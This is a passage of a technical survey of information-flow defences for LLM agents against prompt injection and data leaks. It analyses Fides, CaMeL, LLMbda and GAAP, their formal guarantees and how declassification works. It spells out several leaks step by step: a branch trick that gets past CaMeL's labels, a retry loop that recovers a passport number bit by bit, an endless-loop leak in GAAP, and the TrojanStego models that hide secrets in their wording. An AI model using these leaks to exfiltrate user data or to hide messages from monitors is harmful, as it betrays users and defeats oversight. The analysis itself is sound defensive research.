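In *Permissive Information-Flow Analysis for Large Language Models*, Siddiqui, Gaonkar and colleagues (2024) propose relaxing the worst-case rule by keeping only the labels of inputs that influenced the model's answer. Suppose a prompt contains a public timetable, the passport scan and the tax return, and the user asks when the flight lands. Under the worst-case rule, only the user may read the answer. Under the relaxed rule, the answer could be public if only the timetable influenced it.

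Write C for the set of inputs in the prompt and S for the subset that seems to have mattered. The label changes from the join over all of C to the join over S:

⊔ ℓᵢ for i in C → ⊔ ℓᵢ for i in S.

Since S is part of C, the new label is never stricter than the old one and is often looser. According to Costa and colleagues, the method identifies the influential messages, then has the model write the answer again from those messages alone. The new answer should be about as useful as the original.

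Siddiqui and colleagues tested two versions of their approach. One selects relevant documents and puts them in the prompt. The other uses a nearest-neighbour language model, which predicts the next word partly by looking up similar passages in stored text. They compared both with a simpler method that asks the model to predict the right label for its output. In an agent setting, their approach assigned a more permissive label than this baseline in over 85% of cases. That is a substantial gain in flexibility, but the figure doesn't measure whether the labels were correct.

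Rewriting the answer from S prevents the model from copying the passport number out of a file that is no longer in its input. But the system may have read that file when it selected S, so the selection can depend on the passport number. An attacker who wrote some of the documents might get the system to select a guide to Rome if the number is above 500 million and a guide to Paris otherwise. The answer would then reveal one bit of information about the number, even though it contained only public text.

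Treating the answer as public therefore relies on an estimate that the omitted files made no difference. The risk is greater if a system keeps the original answer and only removes the labels that seem irrelevant, because the model has then read the passport number. If the system underestimates the number's influence on the answer, it could release the whole number under a public label. In both cases, the check before the tool call is still deterministic, but the label it checks may be wrong.

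Stanley and colleagues suggest that GAAP could use such methods to reduce over-tainting when it replans. Kravchenko and colleagues keep the worst-case rule in APPA but would accept looser labels from a method proven sound. A safer option is to remove unneeded files before the model reads anything, using a rule that doesn't depend on the files' contents. The agent then cannot disclose what was in those files, though it may lack something it needs.

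*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* proposes replacing yes-or-no labels with estimates of how much information an output carries about each input. This would let a runtime distinguish a weather search from a copy of the passport scan. The runtime would also need to limit the total leaked across messages, because small leaks add up. If it allowed every message estimated to carry 0.1 bits of a 30-bit passport number, about 300 messages could leak all of it.

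## What the proofs establish

A proof that an agent never leaks private data needs an exact definition of a leak. The standard definition is noninterference, which dates from a 1982 paper by Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer.

### Comparing two runs

Noninterference compares two runs of the same program that differ only in a secret. Suppose the user's request, the tools and the airline's website are the same in both runs, but the passport number is 123456789 in one and 987654321 in the other. The program satisfies noninterference if an outsider sees the same thing in both runs, whatever the two numbers are.

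Write P(p, s) for everything the outsider sees when the program runs with public input p and secret s. For a program that always finishes and makes no random choices, the condition is

P(p, s₁) = P(p, s₂) for all p, s₁ and s₂.

Noninterference rules out implicit flows as well as copying. A plan that searches for hotels in Rome or Paris depending on the passport number violates it, because the travel site can see different searches in two runs that differ only in the passport number.

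Whether data is secret depends on the observer. The airline may see the user's passport number but not their tax return. Garby and colleagues therefore define noninterference separately for each label n. Two inputs look the same to an observer at n if they differ only in data whose labels may not flow to n. Noninterference requires that the results then look the same to that observer too.

Some programs never finish. If a plan runs forever when the passport number is above 500 million, anyone waiting for its output can learn something from the silence. Excluding this leak is hard, because no general method can determine whether a program will finish. Most systems that enforce noninterference therefore use a weaker form, termination-insensitive noninterference, which compares only pairs of runs that both finish:

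if both runs finish, then P(p, s₁) = P(p, s₂).

A secret may then influence whether the program finishes, but nothing else.

Explicit secrecy, the property that Costa and colleagues chose for Fides, is weaker still. It works like a replay:

1. Run the agent on some stored data and record the path it takes, including every tool call.
2. Replay exactly the same path on other data that has the same public items but different secrets.
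3. Check that the public items are still the same afterwards.

If a tool copies the passport scan into a public folder, the replay puts a different scan there, so the agent fails. The hotel plan passes, because a replay of "search for Rome" still searches for Rome whatever the passport number is. In symbols, let g be the combined effect of the path on the stored data, and write d₁ =ₗ d₂ if two sets of data have the same public items. The condition is

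if d₁ =ₗ d₂, then g(d₁) =ₗ g(d₂).

### Why a runtime has to block some harmless runs

A runtime sees only the run in front of it, but noninterference compares that run with others. Consider two plans:

- Plan A searches for Rome if the passport number is above 500 million, and for Paris otherwise.
- Plan B makes the same test but searches for Paris either way.

Plan B reveals nothing. But if the number is below 500 million, both plans test the number and then search for Paris. A runtime that monitors only these steps cannot distinguish the plans, so it must either allow the search in both, which lets plan A leak, or block it in both, which stops a harmless run of plan B.

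Fred Schneider showed in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a monitor that watches a program and stops it when necessary can enforce only "safety" policies, such as "Never email anyone outside the company", where every violation becomes visible at some point in a single run. Noninterference is not a safety policy, because a search for Paris is a leak only if a different passport number would have led to a different search. Michael Clarkson and Schneider later called conditions on whole sets of runs, such as noninterference, "hyperproperties".

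A runtime that can read the plan's code could detect that both branches of plan B are identical. But no program can decide in every case whether two branches behave alike, and an agent's branches may also call outside services or language models that behave unpredictably. The runtime therefore has to use a stricter rule that it can check, which blocks some harmless runs.

Costa and colleagues give up noninterference, which lets them allow most of the harmless runs that enforcing it would block. They conclude that tracking labels during a run can enforce explicit secrecy and safety policies, and they consider this combination sufficient to stop most practical prompt injections. Designers of systems that also track branches have to choose which harmless runs to block.

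### A leak through a branch that never runs

CaMeL tracks some branches. It gives the code inside such a branch a "program counter" label, which records the secrets that influenced whether that code runs. If a plan emails an attacker only when the user's bank balance is above a threshold, the email carries the balance's label even though its text is harmless, so CaMeL blocks it.

Garby and colleagues found that a plan can evade this check by changing a variable inside the branch and sending the email later. Here is a version of their example that uses the passport number:

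1. Set "high" to true.
2. Set "temp" to true.
3. If the passport number is above 500 million, set "temp" to false.
4. If "temp" is true, set "high" to false.
5. If "high" is true, email the attacker.

CaMeL raises a variable's label only when the line that changes the variable actually runs. The table follows both variables through two runs.

| Line | Number above 500 million | Number at or below 500 million |
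|---|---|---|
| 1 | "high" is true, public | "high" is true, public |
| 2 | "temp" is true, public | "temp" is true, public |
| 3 | "temp" becomes false, secret | No change, so "temp" stays public |
| 4 | No change, so "high" stays public | "high" becomes false, public |
| 5 | CaMeL allows the email | The plan sends no email |

In both runs, "high" ends up with a public label and a value that reveals whether the passport number is above 500 million. The email in the first run passes the check because it depends only on "high". The attacker learns one bit from whether the email arrives.

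The mistake is to treat a skipped line as if it had no effect. In the first run, "high" is still true because line 4 was skipped, and whether it was skipped depended on the secret. Fenton described this kind of leak in the 1970s and Denning rewrote it as ordinary code, but researchers rediscovered it decades later. Garby and colleagues note that CaMeL's tracking rules have no formal definition apart from its Python code, which makes such mistakes hard for an auditor to find.

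### Refusing the update

LLMbda prevents this leak by blocking any change to public data inside a branch that depends on a secret. In the program above, if the passport number were over 500 million, line 3 would change "temp", which is public. LLMbda would stop the run there, so the attacker would get no email. With a lower number, the program would finish without sending an email.

LLMbda applies the rule to a program's conversation with the model, because programs can change that conversation but can't reassign variables. Garby and colleagues demonstrated this with a program that told the model to remember that x was false. If a secret was true, the program then told the model to set x to true. Finally, it asked for the value of x. LLMbda stopped the program when it tried to send the second message, because the conversation was public and the decision to send the message depended on the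 secret.

Labeling the conversation "secret" only when the program adds the second message is not enough, because if the secret were false, the program would skip that message and the conversation would stay public. CaMeL makes the same mistake with "high".

A programmer who needs such a branch can label the conversation "secret" before the program reaches the branch. LLMbda then allows the update, but anything the program later reads from the conversation is also secret. Without that label, LLMbda stops even harmless updates, such as setting "temp" to true when it is already true.

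This rule still allows a one-bit leak. The program stops early if the number is above 500 million and finishes otherwise, so anyone who can see whether it finished learns which half of the range contains the number. Termination-insensitive noninterference permits this leak.

### Labelling both branches

GAAP lets the run continue and labels everything that the branch could affect. When its interpreter reaches an "if" statement, it finds the nearest instruction that every path from the "if" to the end of the plan must pass through, called the nearest post-dominator. It then adds the labels of the tested data to the inputs and outputs of every instruction between the "if" and that point, on both paths.

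One of Stanley and colleagues' test attacks shows why this is necessary. Text in a file tells the agent to make one tool call if the user has diabetes and a different one if not. Anyone who can see which call happened learns the diagnosis, although neither call contains it. A plan of this kind might be:

1. Look up "has diabetes".
2. If the answer is yes, go to line 3. Otherwise, go to line 4.
3. Search for hotels in Rome, then go to line 5.
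4. Search for hotels in Paris, then go to line 5.
5. Look up the exchange rate.

The paths rejoin at line 5, so lines 3 and 4 carry the label "has diabetes". GAAP runs them only if the travel site is allowed to have that information. Line 5 doesn't need this permission because the plan reaches it either way.

If the user refuses permission, the search returns an error and the plan continues to line 5. Continuing is important when only one branch contains a forbidden call. Suppose line 4 did nothing. If GAAP stopped the whole plan after blocking line 3, the request for the exchange rate would arrive only when the user did not have diabetes. Because GAAP continues, the request arrives in both cases.

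The error carries the label "has diabetes" too, so later lines can't use it to reveal the diagnosis.

The same approach stops the five-line program. GAAP's plans store values as the outputs of numbered instructions instead of in variables, but the same rule applies. Line 3 would give "temp" the passport label whether or not the assignment runs. Line 4 would then pass that label to "high", and line 5 would pass it to the email. GAAP would block the email and continue if the passport number were high, and the program would not try to send one if it were low. Because both runs would finish, GAAP would avoid the one-bit leak that LLMbda leaves.

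GAAP still blocks harmless calls, including the search in plan B above, where both branches do the same thing.

### Repeating a one-bit leak

A leak of one bit per run can add up, because many agents retry when something goes wrong. CaMeL checks policies inside its interpreter, but an ordinary Python loop outside the interpreter starts the next attempt. Garby and colleagues found that this loop carries no labels. Whether the policy blocked an attempt can depend on a secret, but the next attempt starts with no label recording that dependence.

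An attacker who controls the attempts could recover the whole passport number as follows:

1. In the first attempt, make a forbidden call if the number is above 500 million. Otherwise, stop with an ordinary error.
2. Use the type of error to determine which half of the range contains the number.
3. Repeat the test at the midpoint of that half, and continue until only one number remains.

Each attempt halves the number of possibilities, so 30 attempts are enough. The attacker can then put the number in a public web search, and the runtime will treat it as public text.

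CaMeL censors error messages to reduce the information they can carry between attempts. Garby and colleagues object that this gives no formal guarantee. Limiting retries would also help, since five attempts that each reveal one bit would still leave about 31 million possible passport numbers. But a single bit is enough to reveal a yes-or-no answer, such as whether a patient has a particular disease.

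Garby and colleagues' own agent, Randori, runs its retry loop inside the LLMbda program, where labels apply. If the agent reads secret data and fails, the next attempt inherits the label. This is secure but would soon make the agent useless, so Randori first rehearses by writing and running plans against an artificial version of the tools until one works. It then runs that plan on the real data. Errors in rehearsal can't reveal the user's secrets because the rehearsal contains none. Rehearsing also reduces the risk that a live run will fail halfway and repeat a payment when it restarts.

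GAAP handles the problem by labelling errors. If the planning model reads an error, the next plan inherits that error's labels. A hostile planner could therefore learn which half of the range contains the passport number only if the user had already allowed the model's provider to have the number. Even then, it couldn't pass the answer to a travel site that lacked permission.

These protections cover retries that the system controls. If a separate script ignores labels and restarts an LLMbda program whenever it stops early, the 30-run attack works again.

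### What LLMbda's theorem guarantees

A language model may answer the same prompt differently each time, so two runs can produce different emails even with the same passport number. Garby and colleagues therefore compare probabilities rather than individual runs.

Let μ₀ and μ₁ describe what an observer sees with two different secrets. Here μ₀(q) is the probability that a run with the first secret finishes with the visible result q. These probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the shortfall is the probability that the run doesn't finish:

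div(μ) = 1 − Σ μ(q).

The strictest definition would require μ₀ and μ₁ to be identical. LLMbda satisfies a weaker one, termination-insensitive probabilistic noninterference (TIPNI). It requires that one could make the two sets of probabilities the same just by letting more runs finish. Formally, there must be some ω with

μ₀(q) ≤ ω(q) and μ₁(q) ≤ ω(q) for every q, and Σ ω(q) ≤ 1.

For example, suppose the agent opens an email to a friend with either "Hi" or "Hello". If the passport number is above 500 million, half of the runs that would have chosen "Hi" never finish.

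| Passport number | "Hi" | "Hello" | Doesn't finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| At or below 500 million | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Above 500 million | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The program satisfies TIPNI, with the first row as ω. If the unfinished runs had produced "Hello" instead, the second row would be 0.25 and 0.75. Any ω would then need at least 0.5 for "Hi" and 0.75 for "Hello", which adds up to 1.25, so the program would fail.

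Garby and colleagues tried a simpler definition that compares only the runs that finish, and found it incorrect. In the example, "Hi" makes up half of the finished runs in the first row but only a third in the second, so the program would fail the simpler definition even though the secret affects only whether it finishes.

TIPNI also limits how much the visible results can depend on the secret. Garby and colleagues measure the difference by adding up the gaps between the two sets of probabilities and halving the total. They prove that it can't exceed the average probability of not finishing:

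½ Σ |μ₀(q) − μ₁(q)| ≤ ½ (div(μ₀) + div(μ₁)).

In the example, the left side is ½ × 0.25 = 0.125 and the right side is ½ × (0 + 0.25) = 0.125, so the program leaks as much as the bound allows. For a program that always finishes, the right side is zero, so its visible results must have exactly the same probabilities whatever the secret is.

The measure doesn't count an unfinished run as a result, so an observer who can recognise one learns more than the measure captures. Counting unfinished runs as results doubles the difference in the example to 0.25.

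A run that LLMbda stops for breaking a rule counts as unfinished, so the bound is small only for programs that rarely break rules. A program that LLMbda always stops for high passport numbers and that always finishes for low ones satisfies the theorem, but it reveals one bit to anyone who can see whether it finishes.

The theorem holds for every program in the LLMbda language, including programs that ask a model for code and run it. Generated code starts with the label of the conversation that produced it. If the model has read the passport number, anything its code computes has at least the passport number's label. The proof makes no assumptions about how LLMbda turns the model's text into code, so the theorem holds even if the model's answer is deliberately malformed.

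To prove the theorem, Garby and colleagues define an artificial way of running programs. Whenever a label becomes too secret for the observer, the artificial version skips the rest of that computation and returns an empty value. Write ω₀ and ω₁ for its results with the two secrets. The proof has three parts:

- Skipping never makes a visible result less likely, so μ₀ ≤ ω₀ and μ₁ ≤ ω₁.
- The artificial version never uses the secret, so ω₀ = ω₁.
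- Its probabilities add up to at most 1.

The shared result is therefore the ω that the definition requires. The artificial version has 76 rules, and a gap in any of them could invalidate the argument. Garby and colleagues checked the whole proof with Lean, a program that verifies each step of a proof. A second theorem covers programs that use endorsement.

Lean can't check whether TIPNI is the right definition. But Garby and colleagues derived it from a general theory, then found that Smith and Alpízar had proposed essentially the same property for a simpler language and that Unruh had used an equivalent one in cryptography. This is good evidence that the definition is natural.

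### What the other systems have shown

Costa and colleagues define explicit secrecy and assert that the Fides agent loop can enforce it with any set of tools, but they give no theorem or proof of this. They also assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, which is usually false in practice. Garby and colleagues describe Fides as having a noninterference theorem for one agent loop, which is more than Costa and colleagues claim.

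The definition has a gap that Costa and colleagues don't discuss. It treats the conversation as part of the program and only the tools' stored data as data. Suppose the agent reads the passport number into the conversation and then emails it to a stranger. Replaying this path on other stored data sends the same email, because the conversation still contains the original number. The public result hasn't changed, so the agent satisfies the definition. Fides would still stop the email if its policy forbade the disclosure, because its labels follow data through the conversation. The definition is therefore weaker than Fides's checks, and a useful proof would have to count the conversation as data.

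CaMeL has no comparable theorem. According to Garby and colleagues, its designers call a formal treatment a "crucial direction" for future work.

GAAP has no theorem either. Stanley and colleagues call its tracking "sound and complete" but don't define the terms. Normally, tracking is sound if it misses no flow of private data and complete if it raises no false alarms. GAAP can't be complete in that sense, since it labels the airline's "checked in" message with the passport number.

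Stanley and colleagues argue for soundness on the grounds that the planning language is small enough for the interpreter to label private data wherever it enters a plan and check the labels wherever the data leaves. The argument is plausible and easier to check than one about ordinary Python, but a formal proof would have required them to consider plans that never finish.

| System | Property | What it covers | Support |
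|---|---|---|---|
| Fides | Explicit secrecy | One agent loop with any tools | Formal definition, no printed proof |
| CaMeL | No formal property | Plans in restricted Python | Design and tests |
| LLMbda | TIPNI | Every program in the language | Proof checked by Lean |
| GAAP | Disclosures follow the user's permissions | Every plan in the language | Informal argument and tests |

### An endless loop in GAAP

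Stanley and colleagues claim that GAAP resists attacks that reveal information through tool calls or their absence. They don't discuss endless loops, so the following analysis is an inference from their published rules, not a test of the software. Consider this plan:

1. Look up "passport number".
2. If it is above 500 million, go to line 3. Otherwise, go to line 4.
3. Look up "passport number" again, then go to line 2.
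4. Search a travel site for "weather in Rome".

If the passport number is above 500 million, the plan repeats lines 2 and 3 forever. Otherwise, it goes straight to the search on line 4. The plan can only end by going through line 4, so GAAP treats line 4 as the point where the two paths rejoin. It adds the passport label to the instructions in the loop, but not to the search. The search therefore needs no permission concerning the passport, and the travel site learns one bit about the passport number from whether the search arrives.

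The leak can exceed one bit because an agent makes tool calls while it runs. A hostile plan could search for a hotel room for one guest and then loop forever if the passport number's first digit is 1. Otherwise, it would search for two guests, loop forever if the digit is 2, and so on. The number of guests in the last search to reach the site would reveal the digit, a leak of about 3.3 bits.

A time limit doesn't fix this if GAAP ends the plan when time runs out, because the later searches still never happen. GAAP could instead keep the loop's labels on every instruction after the loop. This would close the leak but bring back much of the over-tainting that the rejoining rule avoids. Or it could refuse plans with loops that depend on private data, which would probably block few errands because few need such a loop.

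The user would notice an agent that hangs and might not run it again, so this leak is much slower than the one through CaMeL's retry loop. But GAAP's guarantee as stated doesn't allow for it.

### Where the theorems stop

A proof about labels assumes the data starts with the right ones. LLMbda treats anything without a label as public and trustworthy, so its theorem doesn't protect a passport number that nobody labelled. GAAP has a safer default because it labels each tool's output with the name of the call, even if nobody has annotated the tool.

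Fides relies on an accurate list of the stored data each tool may read or change. If a tool also reads a file that its developer didn't list, the result can get too loose a label. Even careful labels may be guesses. For example, Costa and colleagues assumed that an email's permitted readers were its sender and recipients, but they acknowledge that it may have been shared more widely.

The tested software can also differ from the published algorithm. In their experiments, Costa and colleagues hid data from the planner if the data was untrusted, but not merely because it was confidential. They relied on the policy check before each tool call to prevent confidentiality violations.

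That check doesn't cover the agent's answer to the user, which Fides treats as harmless by default. Costa and colleagues note that developers can check answers too. An auditor should make sure they do wherever the display can load images or other web content.

LLMbda's theorem compares the results of finished runs, but real tools act while the program is still running. The tools in Garby and colleagues' tests only update a simulated bank account and file system. With a real search tool, a program could make a series of public searches and then break a rule at a point that depends on the secret. As in the GAAP example, the last search would reveal more than one bit of the secret, even though the program never finishes.

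The theorem also assumes that each of the model's answers depends only on the current conversation. Suppose a program sends the passport number to the model in a secret conversation, then returns to a public one. If the provider's service carries information over between conversations, as some chat products do, the model might repeat the number in the public conversation. LLMbda would label that answer "public", and the program could send it to anyone. An operator therefore has to switch off such features and trust the provider to honor that setting.

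Garby and colleagues also prove that their interpreter follows the rules they analysed, which narrows the gap between theory and software. The interpreter runs as a pure function, with no effects of its own, and gets the model's answers from what they call an oracle. In the proof, the oracle can be any fixed function that returns an answer for each numbered request and conversation. If the answers have the assumed probabilities, the interpreter's results do too.

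In live use, the oracle is code that sends the conversation over the internet and returns the model's answer. Lean requires programmers to mark such code "unsafe", and the proofs don't cover what it does. If the code sent a copy of every conversation to a second server, all the theorems would still pass Lean's checks. This code is much smaller than a whole agent, but somebody has to review it by hand.

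## Releasing information on purpose

An agent that never released anything derived from private data would be of little use. In the flight example, the airline's reply carries the passport number's label, so the runtime blocks the agent from telling the friend even that the check-in went through. Every practical system therefore allows exceptions. An auditor should examine these first, because the guarantee doesn't cover data released through them.

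### Declassification and endorsement

Labels in these systems often have two parts, one for trust and one for permitted readers. The airline's reply comes from outside and may contain the passport number, so its label is

(untrusted, {user, airline}).

Declassification deliberately loosens the secrecy part of a label. If the user decides that the friend may read the reply, its label becomes (untrusted, {user, airline, friend}). A mistaken declassification exposes private data. Endorsement deliberately raises the trust part. If the user decides instead that the agent may act on the reply, the label becomes (trusted, {user, airline}), and the friend still can't read it. A mistaken endorsement lets an outsider influence what the agent does.

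Some requests need both endorsement and declassification. For example, the user might ask the agent to email the friend only if the check-in succeeded. The airline's "yes" then triggers an action, which may require endorsement. The friend also learns the airline's answer from the email, which requires declassification.

### Counting what an answer can carry

One way to limit an exception is to limit the number of possible answers. If a quarantined model must choose one of n fixed options, its answer carries at most log₂ n bits, which is one bit for a yes-or-no answer and three for a choice among eight categories. This limit holds no matter how hostile the model is, because it cannot return anything outside the fixed options.

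Several answers can carry much more. A series of k answers with n options each has nᵏ possible outcomes, so it carries up to k × log₂ n bits. Ten answers with eight options each have

8¹⁰ = 1,073,741,824

possible outcomes. There are a billion possible passport numbers, so a hostile model could assign a different series of answers to each one. Ten harmless-looking categories are enough to give away the whole number.

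The count must include every outcome the observer can distinguish. If the observer can also tell when no answer arrives, eight categories give nine possible outcomes, or about 3.2 bits.

### Typed outputs in Fides

Costa and colleagues build this idea into Fides by adding a type to each label. They order the types by how much information a value can carry:

yes or no ⊑ one of a fixed list ⊑ free text.

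The planner specifies the type of answer when it sends a question to the quarantined model. The software running the model allows only tokens that fit this type, a technique called constrained decoding. A policy can allow a yes-or-no answer but block free text from the same source.

In an example from Costa and colleagues, the user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and, if there is one, create a calendar event. The quarantined model first answers yes or no, and the planner reads the answer. If it is "yes", a second call extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar without reading. Because the planner has read an answer derived from untrusted text, a strict policy would block the calendar call. Costa and colleagues suggest relaxing the policy because a single yes or no is unlikely to carry a prompt injection. A malicious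 email can still cause a false "yes", but it can't give the planner new instructions.

This argument is weaker for secrecy, since a single yes or no can reveal a diagnosis. The type also limits each answer individually. Under Fides's rule for combining labels, two yes-or-no answers still have the type "yes or no", although together they carry two bits. A developer who wants to limit the total has to count it separately.

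Costa and colleagues left constrained decoding out of their tests because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need it, so they did not test how well such exceptions work. Garby and colleagues object that the exceptions are hard to audit. When Fides lets a short value through, a reviewer cannot tell from that run whether it was the intended exception or a leak.

### Explicit endorsement in LLMbda

LLMbda makes each exception visible in the program. To treat untrusted data as trusted, a programmer must write "endorse", followed by the new label and the value. A reviewer can search for "endorse" and examine every use.

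Garby and colleagues give the example of an agent that sorts incoming email and puts the category in the subject line of its reply. The email tool accepts only trusted subjects, but the category comes from a quarantined model that has read an untrusted email. The program therefore checks that the category is on a fixed list and then endorses it. The sender can influence which category the agent chooses but can't write the subject line.

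If the program tests the untrusted category first and endorses it inside the resulting branch, the endorsement has no effect, because LLMbda treats everything in that branch as untrusted. Garby and colleagues instead endorse a copy and then compare the copy with the list. If it matches, the program uses the copy. Otherwise, it keeps the original with its untrusted label.

Short lists don't suit every task. Garby and colleagues' banking agent, Randori, endorses account numbers and payment amounts that it finds in files. With endorsement, it completed 36 of 48 runs with one model and 31 with another. Without endorsement, it completed 30 and 26. These differences are small relative to the uncertainty, but they suggest that endorsement is useful. An attacker could put any account number in the file, because no list restricts the choice. Garby and colleagues acknowledge that the endorsement relies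 on the user's decision to have the agent pay the bill in that file.

### Why endorsement cannot leak a secret by itself

LLMbda's "endorse" changes only the trust part of a label. If a program tries to relabel a secret password as "trusted and public", the password becomes trusted but stays secret.

Garby and colleagues' second theorem extends this to whole programs. It guarantees that secrets do not reach public outputs even if an attacker chooses all the untrusted data and the program endorses any of it. As with their first theorem, a secret may still affect whether the program finishes. The proof considers an observer who can see all public data, trusted or not. Endorsement doesn't change what this observer may see, so it can't give them access to a secret.

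However, a policy can make secrecy depend on trust. Kolluri and colleagues' "trusted action" rule, for example, lets private data out if the agent made the decision using only trusted data. Suppose the agent finds an email address in an attacker's message and endorses it. The address then counts as trusted, so the rule could let the agent send the passport number there. The second theorem doesn't cover this, because the rule itself declassifies the number.

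Garby and colleagues note that declassification would be the same construct with the two parts of the label swapped. The theorem would then guarantee that releasing a secret doesn't make untrusted data trusted. It would not limit which secrets the program releases, so declassification needs a separate rule.

### Keeping attackers out of the decision

Steve Zdancewic and Andrew Myers proposed a rule for deliberate releases, called robust declassification, in 2001. Under this rule, an attacker who can tamper with a system should learn no more from its releases than one who only watches. The attacker therefore must not influence what the system releases or when.

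Suppose the user allows the agent to tell a travel forum whether a flight is on time. An attacker might change what the agent posts, getting it to release the user's passport number instead of the flight status. Or the attacker might control when it posts, for example by sending an email that triggers a post only if the user's bank balance is low. The post would contain only the flight status, but the attacker could infer from it that the balance is low.

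Costa and colleagues point out that Fides enforces a form of robust declassification if its policy requires every release to come from a trusted decision. But that guarantee depends on trusting the planner, so if the model is hostile, only the user or fixed code can make the decision.

LLMbda treats code built from untrusted data as untrusted, so endorsements in that code have no effect. But if the program has already endorsed the data, the code runs as trusted and can endorse more of the attacker's data. Garby and colleagues suggest marking each endorsed value and stopping the program if it tries to endorse that value again. They have not yet formally defined the property this is meant to guarantee.

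### What a user's approval releases

In GAAP, Stanley and colleagues' system, users declassify data when they grant a permission. They approve a recipient and a set of labels, but these don't determine the message's content.

Suppose the user tells the agent to ask on a travel forum whether there is a late bus from the airport. The planner has already read the booking email, so GAAP prompts the user to decide whether the forum may receive that email. The user knows the bus question is harmless and approves.

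The approval covers anything in the booking email, so GAAP would allow a hostile model to post the booking reference. If GAAP stores the permission, the model could also include the reference in any later post. The "just once" option prevents later posts, but a single post is enough to leak the reference.

Even a user who reads the post might not notice the leak. A six-character booking reference made of letters and digits has 36⁶ possible values, or about 31 bits. Each choice between two equally natural wordings, such as "Hi" or "Hello", can carry one bit, so a message with about 31 such choices could contain the whole reference without looking unusual. The attacker has to be able to read the message, which makes this a greater danger on a public forum than in an email to a friend.

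### Hidden messages in a model's wording

*TrojanStego* (Meier, Wahle and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a language model could learn to hide secrets in this way. In the paper's scenario, an attacker trains a model to do so and publishes it as a useful tool. A company downloads the model and uses it on private documents. The attacker never sees the prompts, but decodes the secrets from the text the company publishes.

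The researchers trained versions of two small open models, Llama 8B and Ministral 8B. Each prompt contained an ordinary request and a four-letter secret, which the model had to encode as 32 bits in its choice of words. The best Llama model transmitted the exact secret in 87% of tests. The abstract calls the test inputs "held-out prompts", but the detailed results show that the requests had appeared in training and only the secrets were new. When the requests were also new, the rate fell to 56% for Llama and 60% for Ministral.

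Each 32-bit secret also held only about 19 bits of information, because four lowercase letters have 456,976 combinations. When the researchers surrounded the secret with a long passage of other text, the share of correct bits fell from 96% to 71%. Guessing would give 50%.

Meier and colleagues' own test is poor evidence for their claim that the models can evade human detection. Three annotators judged individual texts, half of them from the altered models, and their majority verdict was right about 80% of the time. Odd spelling and capitalisation often made the models' texts recognisable. But the annotators knew what to look for, and an ordinary user approving a message would probably notice less.

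The hidden channel was also easy to disrupt. Further training on about 1,500 ordinary examples stopped the model from transmitting any secret exactly. Rewording the output also damages the hidden message, because the attacker decodes it from the exact wording. Meier and colleagues expect future attackers may find encodings that survive rewording.

A follow-up paper, *Hide and Seek in Embedding Space* (Westphal, Navaie and Rosas, 2026), showed that a defender could fully decode messages sent with the original scheme, but that an attacker could make this harder. Statistical tests of the output gave only a weak signal, because ordinary training also changes how a model writes. Examining the model's internal activity worked better. *Now You (Still) See Me* (Westphal, Douglas and colleagues, 2026) then showed that an attacker could train models to evade this kind of inspection, though specially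 designed test prompts exposed them again.

These experiments show that a deliberately altered model can hide short secrets in readable text, but not that an injected instruction could make an ordinary model do so reliably. The altered model is the relevant case for GAAP, which assumes that the attacker controls everything the model writes.

### Showing the exact message

The runtime can show the user the complete message and make the approval valid only for that message. In APPA, Kravchenko and colleagues tie each approval to the exact call the runtime will send. The model can't reuse the approval, change the recipient or send the message twice. *Agent libOS* (2026) describes a similar one-time release, where the approval also becomes invalid if the version of the source data or the policy changes after the user approves.

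Asking the user to approve each message would let them notice a booking reference in a forum post, but not one hidden in the wording. The user would also have to answer for every message, whereas a stored permission needs only one answer.

Developers could reduce the number of questions by having another model approve messages. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026), every output must pass a check by a separate model, which compares it with the protected records and returns "SAFE" if they seem unrelated. The model can be wrong, and a hidden message is designed to look unrelated to the secret. *Agent libOS* lets such models block a release or refer it to someone else, but not approve it. *SafeFlow* (2026) similarly lets a model point out relevant evidence, but its explanation cannot authorise a release.

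### Fixed templates

A template prevents the model from choosing the wording. Trusted software could write the message to the friend as "Check-in complete: yes. Arrival: 18:00", and the model would propose only the two values.

*Context-to-Execution Integrity for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that trusted code convert each value to a standard form, check it, and release it only for a particular field. Without a standard form, a model could leak up to 1.6 bits by choosing between "18:00", "6 pm" and "six o'clock".

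Checking the value matters more. A day has 1,440 minutes, so a freely chosen arrival time carries about 10.5 bits, and three such times could carry the whole passport number in 31.5 bits. If the code checks the time against the actual booking, the model can't choose the time and so can't hide anything in that field. The friend still learns the arrival time, as the user intended.

Somebody has to write a template and its checks for each kind of message. This is practical for check-ins and calendar invitations, but not for an agent that answers personal email. If a template includes a free-text field, the model can hide data there.

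### A bit budget

A bit budget limits the total information released about each secret. Whenever an outsider receives an answer that might depend on a secret, the runtime adds log₂ n bits to that secret's count, where n is the number of possible answers. When the count reaches the limit, the runtime stops further releases or asks the user to approve more.

Suppose all N values of a secret are equally likely and an attacker receives at most B bits. The attacker can see at most 2ᴮ different outcomes and can make one best guess for each. The chance of guessing the secret is therefore at most

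2ᴮ / N.

For the passport number, a budget of 10 bits gives a chance of about one in a million, and a budget of 20 bits gives about one in a thousand.

The runtime must not reset its count of released bits while the secret is still valid. If the budget were 5 bits a month, an attacker could collect 30 bits in six months, and a passport is valid for years. The runtime should also add up the bits that different outsiders receive, unless it can rule out that they share information.

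The budget works for short, fixed answers but is too strict for ordinary writing. Even a 100-character message limited to lowercase letters and spaces could carry up to 475 bits. The runtime would have to count all of them, because it can't detect which ones the model used to hide something. A budget also counts all bits equally, so a limit that protects a passport number could still let the agent reveal whether the user has diabetes.

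## Leaks through behaviour and timing

In a 1973 note on the confinement problem, Butler Lampson considered a customer who gives private data to a program that someone else wrote. The customer wants the program to do its job without passing the data on. Some of its outputs, such as the bill for using it, are supposed to carry information to the program's owner. Covert channels carry information even though they are, in Lampson's words, "not intended for information transfer at all" (quoted in Metere, 2026, *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*). One of Lampson's examples was the load that a program places on a shared computer, which other users can measure.

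An agent can leak information through its intended channels, which are its messages and the arguments of its tool calls, or through covert channels, such as which web page it opens and when. For example, if an agent reads the user's medical file and then opens a page about insulin, the page's owner can guess some of the file's contents even though the request contains no text from the file.

### What a website can observe

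Liang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Actions Speak Louder than Words*, list six things a website's owner can observe about an agent. They tested each with a page that offered four references, only one of which matched what the agent was looking for. The attacker had to infer the matching reference from the site's request log.

| What the site observes | Most bits per signal | Correct inferences |
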